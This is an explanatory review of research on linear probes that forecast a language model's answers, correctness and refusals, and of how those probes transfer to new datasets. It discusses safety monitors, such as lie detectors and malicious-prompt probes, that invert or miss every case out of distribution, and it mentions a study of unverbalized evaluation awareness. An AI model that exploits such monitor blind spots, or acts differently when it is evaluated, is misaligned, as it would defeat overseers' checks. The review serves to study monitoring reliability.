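# Do probes that predict a language model's choices work in new situations?

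## How a probe forecasts a choice, and what counts as a new situation

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Researchers train the probe without changing the model, usually to find out what information the activations carry, such as the topic of a sentence or whether a statement is true. Some probes run before the model has written its answer and forecast what the answer will be, whether it will be right, or what action the model will take. Such a forecast takes very little computation compared with generating the text, so it could save resources or give early warning of a refusal, an error or a harmful act.

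These probes often do well on unseen examples from the dataset they were trained on. In practice, someone would want to use a probe on questions, subjects and tasks that its training data never covered, which is harder. Whether it still works there depends on what it learned during training.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is the activation. Most research on probes takes it from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the sum for token t at layer l as

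h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

The attention term brings in information from the tokens up to and including t. The MLP term is the output of a small network that works on one token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

Anyone building a probe has to choose which layer and token to read. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that early layers usually give poor forecasts and that whether middle or late layers work better depends on the task. Most probes read the last token of the prompt, since attention lets its activation draw on everything before it. An activation taken at this point, after the model has read the prompt and before it writes its first token, is called a pre-generation activation. Other designs average over many tokens or learn which tokens to weight. Bajwa and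 Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared these designs on one model. They found that averaging worked best when the evidence was spread over a whole conversation, while the last token worked best when two kinds of reply differed mainly in their final word.

Choosing a probe's position is harder once the model has begun its chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before a final answer. Just before the model writes a candidate's name, its activation must carry the information needed to produce that name. A probe at that point may pick up the next word when its builder thinks it has found the final decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that in two model families, probes fitted before an intermediate mention of a candidate recovered that mention far better than the final answer. With another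 model and task, though, probes recovered the final answer better.

### Two training rules

A linear probe reduces the activation h to a single score, w·h + b. The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, b is a fixed offset, and the dot means multiply matching entries and add the results. The vector w is called the probe's direction. Only movement of h along w changes the score, so the score does not reflect most of what goes on in the model.

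Logistic regression, one of the two usual training rules, turns the score into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A score of zero corresponds to p = 0.5, so zero is the default threshold.

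The other rule needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The threshold is the midpoint between the two averages. The probe classifies an activation as positive if it lies on the positive side of that midpoint, measured along w.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for the simpler rule, the difference of means. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its weights to cancel the interference from the second feature. That helps on data like the training data, but w no longer points along the truth direction. In their tests, however, the two rules classified about equally well, and the difference of means did better only when they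 edited activations to change the model's output. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied probes that flag breaches of written rules. They found that logistic regression matched or slightly outperformed the difference of means at every training-set size from 2 to 200 pairs.

The choice of rule probably matters less for transfer than the choice of data. A few hundred examples are far too few to determine a probe's direction. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes with between 3,584 and 5,120 weights to 450 prompts. When a probe has more weights than training examples, many directions will normally separate the two training classes perfectly, and those directions can give opposite predictions for a prompt from a new situation.

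### What a choice probe forecasts

A choice probe is trained to predict something the model will go on to do, so the model's own output supplies the labels and nobody has to add them by hand. The simplest target is the answer the model will give. Ashok and May prompted Llama-3.1-8B to write an explanation and then pick an option in multiple-choice questions, such as whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone. They took the activation at layer 18 of 32 for the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Explanation", and trained a linear probe to predict which option the model would eventually pick. They used a validation set to look for a confidence level above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. When the probe's confidence was below that level, they let the model write out its answer as usual.

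Whether the answer will be correct is a different target, because it depends on the world as well as on the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave several models open-ended trivia questions and marked the replies against an answer key. Their probe is the difference between the model's mean activations on questions it got right and on questions it got wrong, measured before it starts to answer. A probe like this has to find something like the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

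For models that can use tools, a probe may forecast an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to forecast whether a reasoning model would call a tool. They report very confident forecasts from pre-generation activations, in some cases before the model had produced any reasoning tokens.

The source of the training text also matters. On-policy data is text that the probed model produced on its own. Off-policy data is text that people or another model wrote, or that the probed model wrote under instructions about what to write. A choice probe's labels come from the model's own behaviour, but many probes for lies and deception are trained on replies that researchers wrote for the model.

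Unlike probes that forecast a choice, truth probes are trained to predict whether a statement is true, regardless of what the model says next. A model playing a role can easily assert something that a good truth probe would score as false. Truth probes are still relevant to forecasting because they are the longest-studied case of a learned direction failing to transfer, and that kind of failure isn't specific to truth. Marks and Tegmark recount, for example, that some early truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

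### Grades of novelty

An in-distribution test uses unseen examples from the same dataset as the probe's training data. An out-of-distribution test uses a dataset, format, subject, behaviour or environment that was not in the training data. Transfer is how well a probe performs on an out-of-distribution test without retraining. The tests below are ordered roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Test | What changes | Example |
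|---|---|---|
| New examples | Only the individual items | Unseen questions from the training dataset |
| New dataset, same task | Who wrote the items, and how | Training on seven multiple-choice sets, testing on an eighth |
| New format | The layout of question or answer | From multiple choice to free-form answers |
| New subject | The knowledge or skill involved | From trivia to arithmetic |
| New behaviour | The thing to forecast or detect | From deception to flattery |
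| New agent environment | Tools, feedback and length of task | From single questions to many steps of running commands |

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

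Results from Sadhu and colleagues show the general pattern, in which performance falls as the test examples differ more from the training examples. Their direction averaged an AUROC of 0.849 when its training examples came from the same source as the test. It averaged 0.728 on sources left out of training, and fell to about chance (0.55 and 0.48) when they withheld every source on safety or every source on regulation.

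The order within the table is less dependable. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) on subjects such as cities and translations, then tested them on arithmetic in the same template. The best score fell from 0.976 to 0.879. Their probes for high-stakes situations were trained on synthetic single prompts, and all scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real multi-turn conversations. In these tests, changing the format and source lowered scores more than changing the subject did.

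Whether a probe still works after the model changes is a separate question. Tsatsos kept the task fixed and applied probes for harmful requests from base models to further-trained versions of those models. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the original prompt set changed by less than 0.03 in every case.

### Ranking, thresholds and a worked example

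AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, while accuracy also depends on a threshold chosen from the training data. A probe can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Suppose a model is about to act or not act, and its activation has only two numbers. The first is the choice, +1 for "act" and −1 for "not act". The second is twice the value of a cue, such as whether the prompt contains the word "urgent" (+1 if it does, −1 if it doesn't). In training, the cue always equals the choice, so every "act" activation is (1, 2) and every "not act" activation is (−1, −2). The difference between the two means is w = (2, 4) and their midpoint is (0, 0), so the threshold on the score is 0.

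This probe separates its training data perfectly, with scores of 10 and −10. But it puts twice as much weight on the cue as on the choice, because the cue changes the activation more. The cue is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. Logistic regression with the usual penalty finds the same direction here, since all the training points lie on one line.

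If the cue is reversed, an "act" case becomes (1, −2) and scores 2×1 + 4×(−2) = −6, while a "not act" case becomes (−1, 2) and scores +6, so every pair is in the wrong order. If instead the cue is stuck at +1, because every prompt in the new setting contains "urgent", the "act" case scores 10 and the "not act" case scores 6. The probe then ranks every pair correctly, but both scores are above the threshold of 0, so it forecasts "act" every time. The table also includes the case where the cue is unrelated to the choice. Its accuracy figures assume equal numbers of the two choices.

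| Cue in the test | Score for "act" | Score for "not act" | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the choice, as in training | 10 | −10 | 1 | 100% |
| Reversed | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed at +1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| Unrelated to the choice | 10 or −6 | 6 or −10 | 0.75 | 50% |

If the training data pair each value of the cue equally often with each choice, the cue averages out of both means. The direction becomes w = (2, 0), the scores are +2 and −2 in every row, and both problems disappear. Without such data, a fixed cue is easier to correct than a reversed one, because a few labelled examples from the new setting would be enough to place the threshold near 8. If the cue is reversed, no threshold makes the probe accurate. Flipping the probe's sign would, but only someone with labels from the new setting would know to do that.

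Both faults occur in real probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of reversal in truth and lie probes. It uses a test where the true answer always disobeys an instruction. For example, the model is asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and replies either "(13)" or "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tested had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the obedient but false answer as truer. The exception scored 0.956 but was inverted on other tests. The paper's own probe, whose training data included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, scored 1.0.

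When Sadhu and colleagues moved their compliance probes from one regulatory domain to another, the probes ranked examples almost as well as before, with an average AUROC of 0.943 against 0.952 in the original domain, but the thresholds did not transfer reliably. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms in the original domain gave 26 to 31% in the worst domain pairs, and accuracy at the midpoint threshold fell from 0.903 to 0.556 in the worst cases. Tsatsos found a similar problem with two sets of harmful requests, where a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one set caught only 19 to 34% in the other.

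A large drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Wang and colleagues trained probes to flag malicious prompts and got over 98% accuracy in distribution. But one probe, on Gemma-3-27b, flagged none of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a dataset it had not been trained on. A shift in all the scores could cause this without harming the probe's ranking of prompts. Here the ranking was also worse, because the same probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in another new dataset, so the flagged prompts scored higher than everything in HarmBench.

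### Text-only baselines and control tasks

The cue in the worked example was in the prompt, so a classifier might be able to predict the choice without the model's activations. A text-only baseline tests this by training a second classifier on the same labels, using only the words of the prompt. The baseline may simply count words, or it may use text embeddings (numerical summaries of the question from a separate model), as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier on the prompt text and always guessing the more common label.

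Many high probe scores are only slightly better than such a baseline. On the datasets where Wang and colleagues' probes exceeded 98%, classifiers that counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%. Tsatsos used a harder prompt set, XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on it, and the best text classifier reached 0.73. On the second prompt set, the probes' lead was 0.03 to 0.20. Because the lead varies this much, the comparison is worth repeating on each dataset.

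A forecast can be useful even when a text baseline beats it. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines the answer, so any forecast could in principle be made from the text alone. Comparing a probe with the baseline only tests whether a simple classifier predicts better from activations than from words. For decisions, this comparison can still help show when the model decides. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, reports that probes beat a word-based classifier only modestly before the chain of thought and by a wide margin after it. An early forecast in that setting probably reflects the kind of prompt more than a decision already made.

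Control tasks address another worry, that the probe has learned the task itself and uses little information from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate at naming parts of speech, the real task, and 71.2% accurate on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

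A probe can have high selectivity and still track a cue rather than the choice. The probe in the worked example would easily pass a control task, because it has little capacity to memorise and the cue is in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which is too strong a conclusion for forecasting. Only data in which the cue doesn't match the choice can show that the probe is tracking the cue.

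Choosing the best layer needs its own control. When Sadhu and colleagues put random directions through their layer selection, which keeps the best of 17 layers, the average AUROC was 0.71. Their probe's 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.71 rather than the 0.5 a reader would naturally assume. On published truthfulness and sentiment tasks, the same procedure gave random directions AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.65.

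## Forecasting answers on datasets the probe has not seen

Ashok and May tested the Llama-3.1-8B probe described above on new datasets for the same task, which is the mildest out-of-distribution test. They did this for multiple-choice questions and for sentiment. The system uses the model's written answer when the probe isn't confident, and on the unseen datasets it saved a lot of computation and lost little accuracy. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often the confident forecasts were right.

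### Results on familiar datasets

Ashok and May began with eight multiple-choice datasets, ranging from school science to medical entrance exams. For each question they kept the correct option and one random wrong option, so a guess is right half the time. The forecasts matched the model's later answer more often than chance on all eight datasets. Agreement was 88% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, but poor on three others, including the medical exams. When the probe could defer, it was confident on an average of 37% of the test questions.

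Ashok and May then added datasets on sentiment, news topics, toxicity and fact-checking, for a total of 27. Whenever the probe was confident, the system returned its forecast and generated no text. They measured computation in forward passes, each a single run of the network that normally produces one token. The average saving was 65% and the smallest was 4.7%. Accuracy fell by 1.34 percentage points in the worst case but rose by 0.46 points on average. They published a version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later in 2025. Its abstract has the same 65% across 27 datasets, but it describes the accuracy loss as "negligible" and no longer includes a worst case.

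It may seem odd that accuracy rose, since the probe only learns to copy the model. The explanation is that agreement and accuracy are different things. Ashok and May found that the model was more likely to be wrong on the questions where the probe misjudged it. With two options, a probe that disagrees with a wrong answer must have picked the right one. So for two-option tasks

accuracy loss = share of cases where the probe differs and the model is right − share where the probe differs and the model is wrong

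Different levels of agreement can therefore produce the same loss of accuracy. Suppose the probe answers 810 of 1,000 questions. If it changes 53 right answers to wrong and 30 wrong answers to right, accuracy falls by 2.3 points and the probe agrees with the model about 90% of the time. If it changes 93 right answers to wrong and 70 wrong answers to right, accuracy also falls by 2.3 points, but agreement is only 80%. This difference may not matter to someone who just wants answers that take less compute, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model will do.

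When Ashok and May instead trained probes to forecast wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions, the results were close to random. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a usable signal in other models and question sets.

### Leaving one dataset out

For the transfer test, Ashok and May held out each multiple-choice and sentiment dataset in turn, then trained the probe and set its confidence threshold on all the other datasets of the same kind. The table compares the results with those from the ordinary test.

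| Test | Datasets | Average saving | Average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset for training and test | 27, from five tasks | 65% | −0.46 points (a gain) |
| Test dataset left out of training | Multiple choice and sentiment only | 81% | 2.3 points |
| OpenBookQA (school science) left out | 1 | 68% | 0.4 points |

The saving was larger on unseen data, which is surprising because a good probe should have lower confidence on unfamiliar questions and defer more often. One possible reason is that the two averages cover different tasks. Sentiment is often obvious from the text, so an average over only multiple choice and sentiment could be higher even if the saving on each dataset stayed the same.

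The change of tasks probably can't account for all of the increase. Ashok and May list eight multiple-choice and ten sentiment datasets. If the 81% is a plain average over these 18, and the probe answered every sentiment question, the multiple-choice datasets must have averaged a saving of at least 57%, because (18 × 81 − 10 × 100) / 8 is about 57. On familiar multiple-choice data, the probe had been confident on only 37% of questions. The saving isn't quite the same measure as the share of questions the probe answers, but it should be close to that share or a little below it, since the probe tended to be less confident where outputs were long. So confident forecasts seem to have become more common on unseen multiple-choice datasets.

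Overconfidence would explain this, and there is some sign of it elsewhere in the paper. On one reading-comprehension dataset, Ashok and May trained probes on tokens from early in the question. Those probes were barely better than chance, yet their confidence was about as high as that of probes on the final tokens. Another explanation is that a probe trained on seven datasets may simply be better than a probe trained on one, because it has seen more examples. The pooled threshold also matters. Confident forecasts have to reach 90% agreement over the whole validation pool, so easy datasets can make up for hard ones. A hard dataset calibrated alone might never reach 90%, in which case the system would defer on all of it. With the lower threshold that easier data allows, the system answers more questions and makes more mistakes. *Fast yet Safe* describes the same trade-off in networks that stop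 computing at an early layer, where a lower threshold gives larger savings and generally worse predictions.

One could decide between these explanations by comparing the share of questions the probe answers, and its agreement with the model on those questions, for the same dataset in both conditions. Cost and accuracy loss are not enough to decide, for the reason given above.

Some of the left-out datasets also resembled datasets that were still used for training. OpenBookQA asks about elementary science, as do ARC and QASC, which both stayed in the training data. The 0.4-point loss on OpenBookQA is therefore good evidence that the probe can handle different authors and wording, but weaker evidence that it can handle new subjects. AuditorSentiment is a relabelled version of Financial Phrasebank, so leaving out one of them may still leave some of its sentences in training. Ashok and May converted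 every dataset to two classes so that one probe could work on all of them, which removed differences in format that a probe would meet in practice.

Other studies also find that some of the signal carries over to new datasets. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes on prompt activations from eight models to forecast the option each model would pick after explaining itself. They trained on one of two commonsense question sets and tested on the other, and the forecasts stayed above the random baseline. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a harder transfer, from the general-knowledge test MMLU to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. Without retraining, probes that also read the chain of thought were 68% accurate on one model and 51% on another, where guessing would give 25%. These accuracies are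 well above chance but too low for a system that returns every forecast as the answer, so the rule for when to defer matters a lot.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Ashok and May base their deferral on conformal prediction, a general method for turning a classifier's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It needs n labelled validation cases that the classifier did not train on. For each validation case, compute

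s = 1 − p(label)

where p(label) is the probability that the probe assigned to the model's actual answer, so a high s means a bad forecast. Choose a tolerated error rate α, and let q be the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new prompt, the prediction set contains every answer whose own score, 1 − p(answer), is at most q. The guarantee is

P(the set contains the model's answer) ≥ 1 − α

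With 99 validation cases and α = 0.1, k = 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the model's answer. This holds even if the probe is bad, but a bad probe produces larger sets, often with every option in them.

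The argument depends on the validation and test cases being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one dataset satisfy this condition. A validation set from seven datasets and a test set from an eighth generally do not, so the guarantee does not apply to the leave-one-out test. Those results describe only the particular datasets tested.

Even on exchangeable data, the guarantee is weaker than a deferring system needs. It covers all cases together, but the system's user wants to know how often the probe is right when it gives a single answer. Suppose there are 1,000 two-option questions, and the probe's prediction set contains one option for 600 of them and both options for the other 400. The sets with both options can't miss. With 90% coverage, there could be 100 misses among the 600 single answers, and only 83% of those answers would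 be right.

Ashok and May state the guarantee for the single forecast the system returns, as though it had the same 1 − α floor. The rule they actually use is different again. It looks for the lowest cut-off q that satisfies

(confident validation cases forecast correctly) / (all confident validation cases) ≥ α

where a case counts as confident if the probe's highest probability is at least q. If no cut-off works, the system defers on everything. They set α to 0.9, so α is now the accuracy they want, whereas in the earlier formula it was the error they would tolerate. Put into the earlier formula, 0.9 would guarantee only 10%.

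This rule is a sensible way to choose a threshold, because it targets accuracy among confident cases. However, it differs from the conformal procedure, so that procedure's proof doesn't apply to it. The rule tries many cut-offs on a finite sample without correcting for chance, so it will sometimes pick one that reached 90% by luck. Requiring some margin above the target would be safer. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) treats the similar problem of when to stop a model's reasoning as risk control, where the aim is to limit the error rate while using as little computation as possible.

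### The same threshold in a new domain

Suppose the rule picks a cut-off of 0.8, at which the probe makes 200 confident forecasts on the validation set and gets 180 right (these counts are invented). That is exactly 90%, so the rule accepts the cut-off. Sampling error alone means the true accuracy could be below 90%, since the usual 95% interval for 180 out of 200 runs from about 85% to 93%.

The system then moves to a new domain and again makes 200 confident forecasts, of which 140 are right.

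| Data | Confident forecasts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| New domain | 200 | 140 | 60 | 70% |

Errors have tripled, and chance is not a plausible explanation, because a process that is right 90% of the time would almost never get only 140 of 200 forecasts right. The new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. The system still answers the same number of questions with the same apparent confidence, because it only checks whether the probe's top probability is above 0.8. A shift in the activations can raise that probability without making the forecast more accurate.

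A choice probe needs no human labels, so anyone can choose a new cut-off after letting the model finish a few hundred answers in the new domain. This restores accuracy if forecasts with higher probabilities are still more likely to be right. If 80 of the 200 forecasts had a probability above 0.95 and 73 of those were right, a cut-off of 0.95 would bring accuracy back to 91%, but the probe would defer on the other 120. If the wrong forecasts had probabilities just as high as the right ones, no cut-off would help and the probe would need retraining. Another approach is to make the confidence estimate sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) reports that such an estimate was more robust on out-of-distribution inputs than methods that use only a classifier's output probabilities.

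### Refusals, formats and low confidence

Ashok and May applied the same method to behaviours other than choosing an answer. In the abstention tests, they told the model to reason about a question and then decline if it was unanswerable, or to refuse if a request was malicious. The probe made confident forecasts for a little over 15% of one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, 44% of another, and 83% of the malicious and benign requests. These forecasts were right more than 90% of the time. According to the abstract of the later version, a warning system built on the probes cut jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) by 91%.

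Format errors were harder to predict, especially when the prompt asked for JSON, a structured data format. The probe deferred on every case in one of three question sets. In the other two, it was confident on somewhat more than 8% of cases, and agreement was as low as 84%. That is below the 90% target on familiar data, consistent with the earlier point that the threshold rule doesn't guarantee its target.

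Forecasts of low confidence covered the fewest cases, typically around 4%. One version used the model's own statement that it was confident or unsure as the label. The other used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens it wrote. In the perplexity version, Ashok and May kept only the top and bottom quarters of the answers. This made the task easier than it would be in practice, where half of all answers fall in between.

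The leave-one-dataset-out test covered none of these behaviours, so its results don't directly support using a refusal or format probe on new data. Refusal probes need particular caution because they may mostly be recognising malicious prompts. The probes in *False Sense of Security* that did this very well on familiar data could miss every malicious prompt in a new dataset.

### Answers that depend on the reasoning

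Ashok and May also report that probes do worse when the model's output is long, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between output length and agreement was −0.061, which would account for less than half a percent of the variation. Length may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a long explanation can justify an answer that was fixed from the start.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used difference-of-means probes to forecast the final answers of five models of up to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. The probes read the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:". Their AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for judging the plausibility of sentences about sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning improved accuracy most on logical deduction,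 and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out those answers while they write. Pushing activations along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than pushing them equally hard in unrelated directions, so the direction has some influence on the answer.

Their explanation fits the differences across tasks better than those within the logic task. On that task, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points of accuracy from reasoning and had the best probe, at 0.88. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst, at 0.69. The smaller model was only 62% accurate, so some of its answers may have been close to guesses. Cox and colleagues sampled outputs with some randomness, so a model only slightly more likely to answer "yes" than "no" will still answer "no" on many runs. If it answers "yes" on 70% of reruns, the best possible forecast of a single run is right 70% of the time. *Forecasting Future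 Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) accordingly treats the spread of answers over reruns and the answer in the current run as separate targets.

The low scores on logic limit what transfer can achieve, although they are not failures of transfer themselves, because each of these probes was tested on the dataset it was trained on. Most of Ashok and May's multiple-choice sets ask for knowledge or common sense, where the answer may well be available before the explanation starts. On a new dataset that needs several steps of deduction, the probe would have less information about the answer, and a reliable system would have to defer on most questions. Answers may also be easier to predict than other behaviour. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes applied just before the reasoning began had a median AUROC of only 0.66 across four benchmarks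 when predicting whether the model would emit a particular marker.

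## Forecasting whether an answer will be correct, across subjects

A probe can use the model's confidence or the question's difficulty to forecast whether an answer will be correct, not just which answer the model will give. Probes trained on trivia do this fairly well for other factual questions and for simple arithmetic. They perform close to chance on mathematical word problems, although probes trained on such problems can forecast success on them.

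### An early forecast of what a model knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knows the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia set, then added a new output to the model and adjusted all its weights to predict the share of correct answers. Unlike a probe, this method changes the model, so the scores aren't directly comparable with later ones, but the study did measure transfer. The table gives the AUROC.

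| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The forecast trained on trivia alone ranked arithmetic problems better than trivia. On LAMBADA it gave almost every item a low probability and ranked poorly. GSM8K was in neither training set, so the rise from 0.62 to 0.75 is evidence that more varied training helps on an unfamiliar task. The probabilities on GSM8K were still unreliable, going from mostly too low to too high.

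The forecast also changed appropriately when relevant text was added to the prompt, which never happened in training. The model gave an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The forecast rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested a much simpler forecast, the difference-of-means probe, on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model and trained the probe on most of the rest. They then tested it without retraining on five other datasets:

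- the birth years of notable people
- the countries that cities belong to
- sums such as 5 plus 2 or 531 times 955
- the countries that won particular Olympic events
- GSM8K

All the questions were open-ended, so lucky guesses were rare, and the models answered without random sampling.

| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
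| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

For five of the six models, the probe had a higher AUROC on cities than on the trivia it was trained on. This can happen because some datasets are easier to rank than others. The cities dataset, for example, may mix very famous cities with very obscure ones. A small fall or a rise in AUROC is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the signal carried over.

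Training on about 160 trivia questions was enough for fairly robust performance, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000. GSM8K scores stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions were in the training set.

### Text embeddings and stated confidence

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe with two forecasts that don't use activations. One comes from a classifier trained on text embeddings of the trivia questions. For the other, they asked the model in a separate prompt how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer correctly. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

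| Forecast | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Text embeddings (logistic regression) | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

On the other five models, the logistic text classifier beat the probe on trivia by about 0.05. A more flexible classifier, built from decision trees, beat it on trivia for all six. Outside trivia, the probe beat the logistic classifier on people, cities and arithmetic for every model, and on medals for all but one. The logistic classifier scored only 0.34 to 0.53 on arithmetic.

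This is probably because the text classifier learned which trivia topics and wordings each model tends to get wrong, which doesn't help with multiplication. The probe's input depends on how the model processes each question, so the probe can detect uncertainty about a subject that was missing from the probe's training data. Even when a text baseline beats the probe in distribution, the probe may therefore transfer better.

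The smaller models' stated confidence was often useless, with AUROCs at or near 0.5, as would happen if a model gave nearly the same percentage every time. The 70B model's stated confidence was much better on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with the probe's 0.84. The 70B model therefore doesn't fit Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' statement that the probe improved on the best baseline by 28 to 39 points on arithmetic.

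Part of the probe's shortfall may come from the choice of layer. In the 70B model, the probe worked best on trivia at layer 76 of 80, but at layer 32 its AUROC was 0.98 on arithmetic and 0.63 on GSM8K. Knowing that layer 32 was the better choice would require labelled arithmetic answers. The GSM8K figure is also the best of about 20 layers, so some of the gain could be luck.

Thresholds transferred less well than rankings, as with the compliance probes described earlier. With the threshold set on trivia, the 70B probe was only 52% accurate on arithmetic despite its AUROC of 0.84. A probe trained on arithmetic reached 94%. Ministral's trivia probe also had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities but was only 50% accurate. Without labelled answers from the new subject to reset the threshold, the probe is only useful for ranking questions by the risk of a wrong answer.

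### Why narrow datasets give different directions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the other datasets. Most of these probes worked on their own dataset, but their directions were mostly nearly at right angles to one another. The main exceptions were the directions for the cities and notable people datasets, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction.

One explanation is that each direction mixes a general signal with cues specific to its dataset. If a model knows recent Olympic results better than old ones, for instance, the medals direction will partly track the date of the Games. Write a direction as

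w = c + s

where c is the general part and s is specific to the dataset. If the specific parts are at right angles to c and to each other, the cosine similarity of two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 at right angles) is

cos(w₁, w₂) = |c|² / (|w₁| |w₂|), where |w|² = |c|² + |s|²

Suppose the general signal c has length 1, and the directions from two narrow datasets each also have a specific part of length 3. The similarity between these directions is 1/10, which looks like almost no agreement even though both contain c. A broad dataset has many cues that apply to only a few of its questions, so they tend to average out. If the specific part of its direction has length 0.5, its similarity to each narrow direction is about 0.28, and most of its length comes from c.

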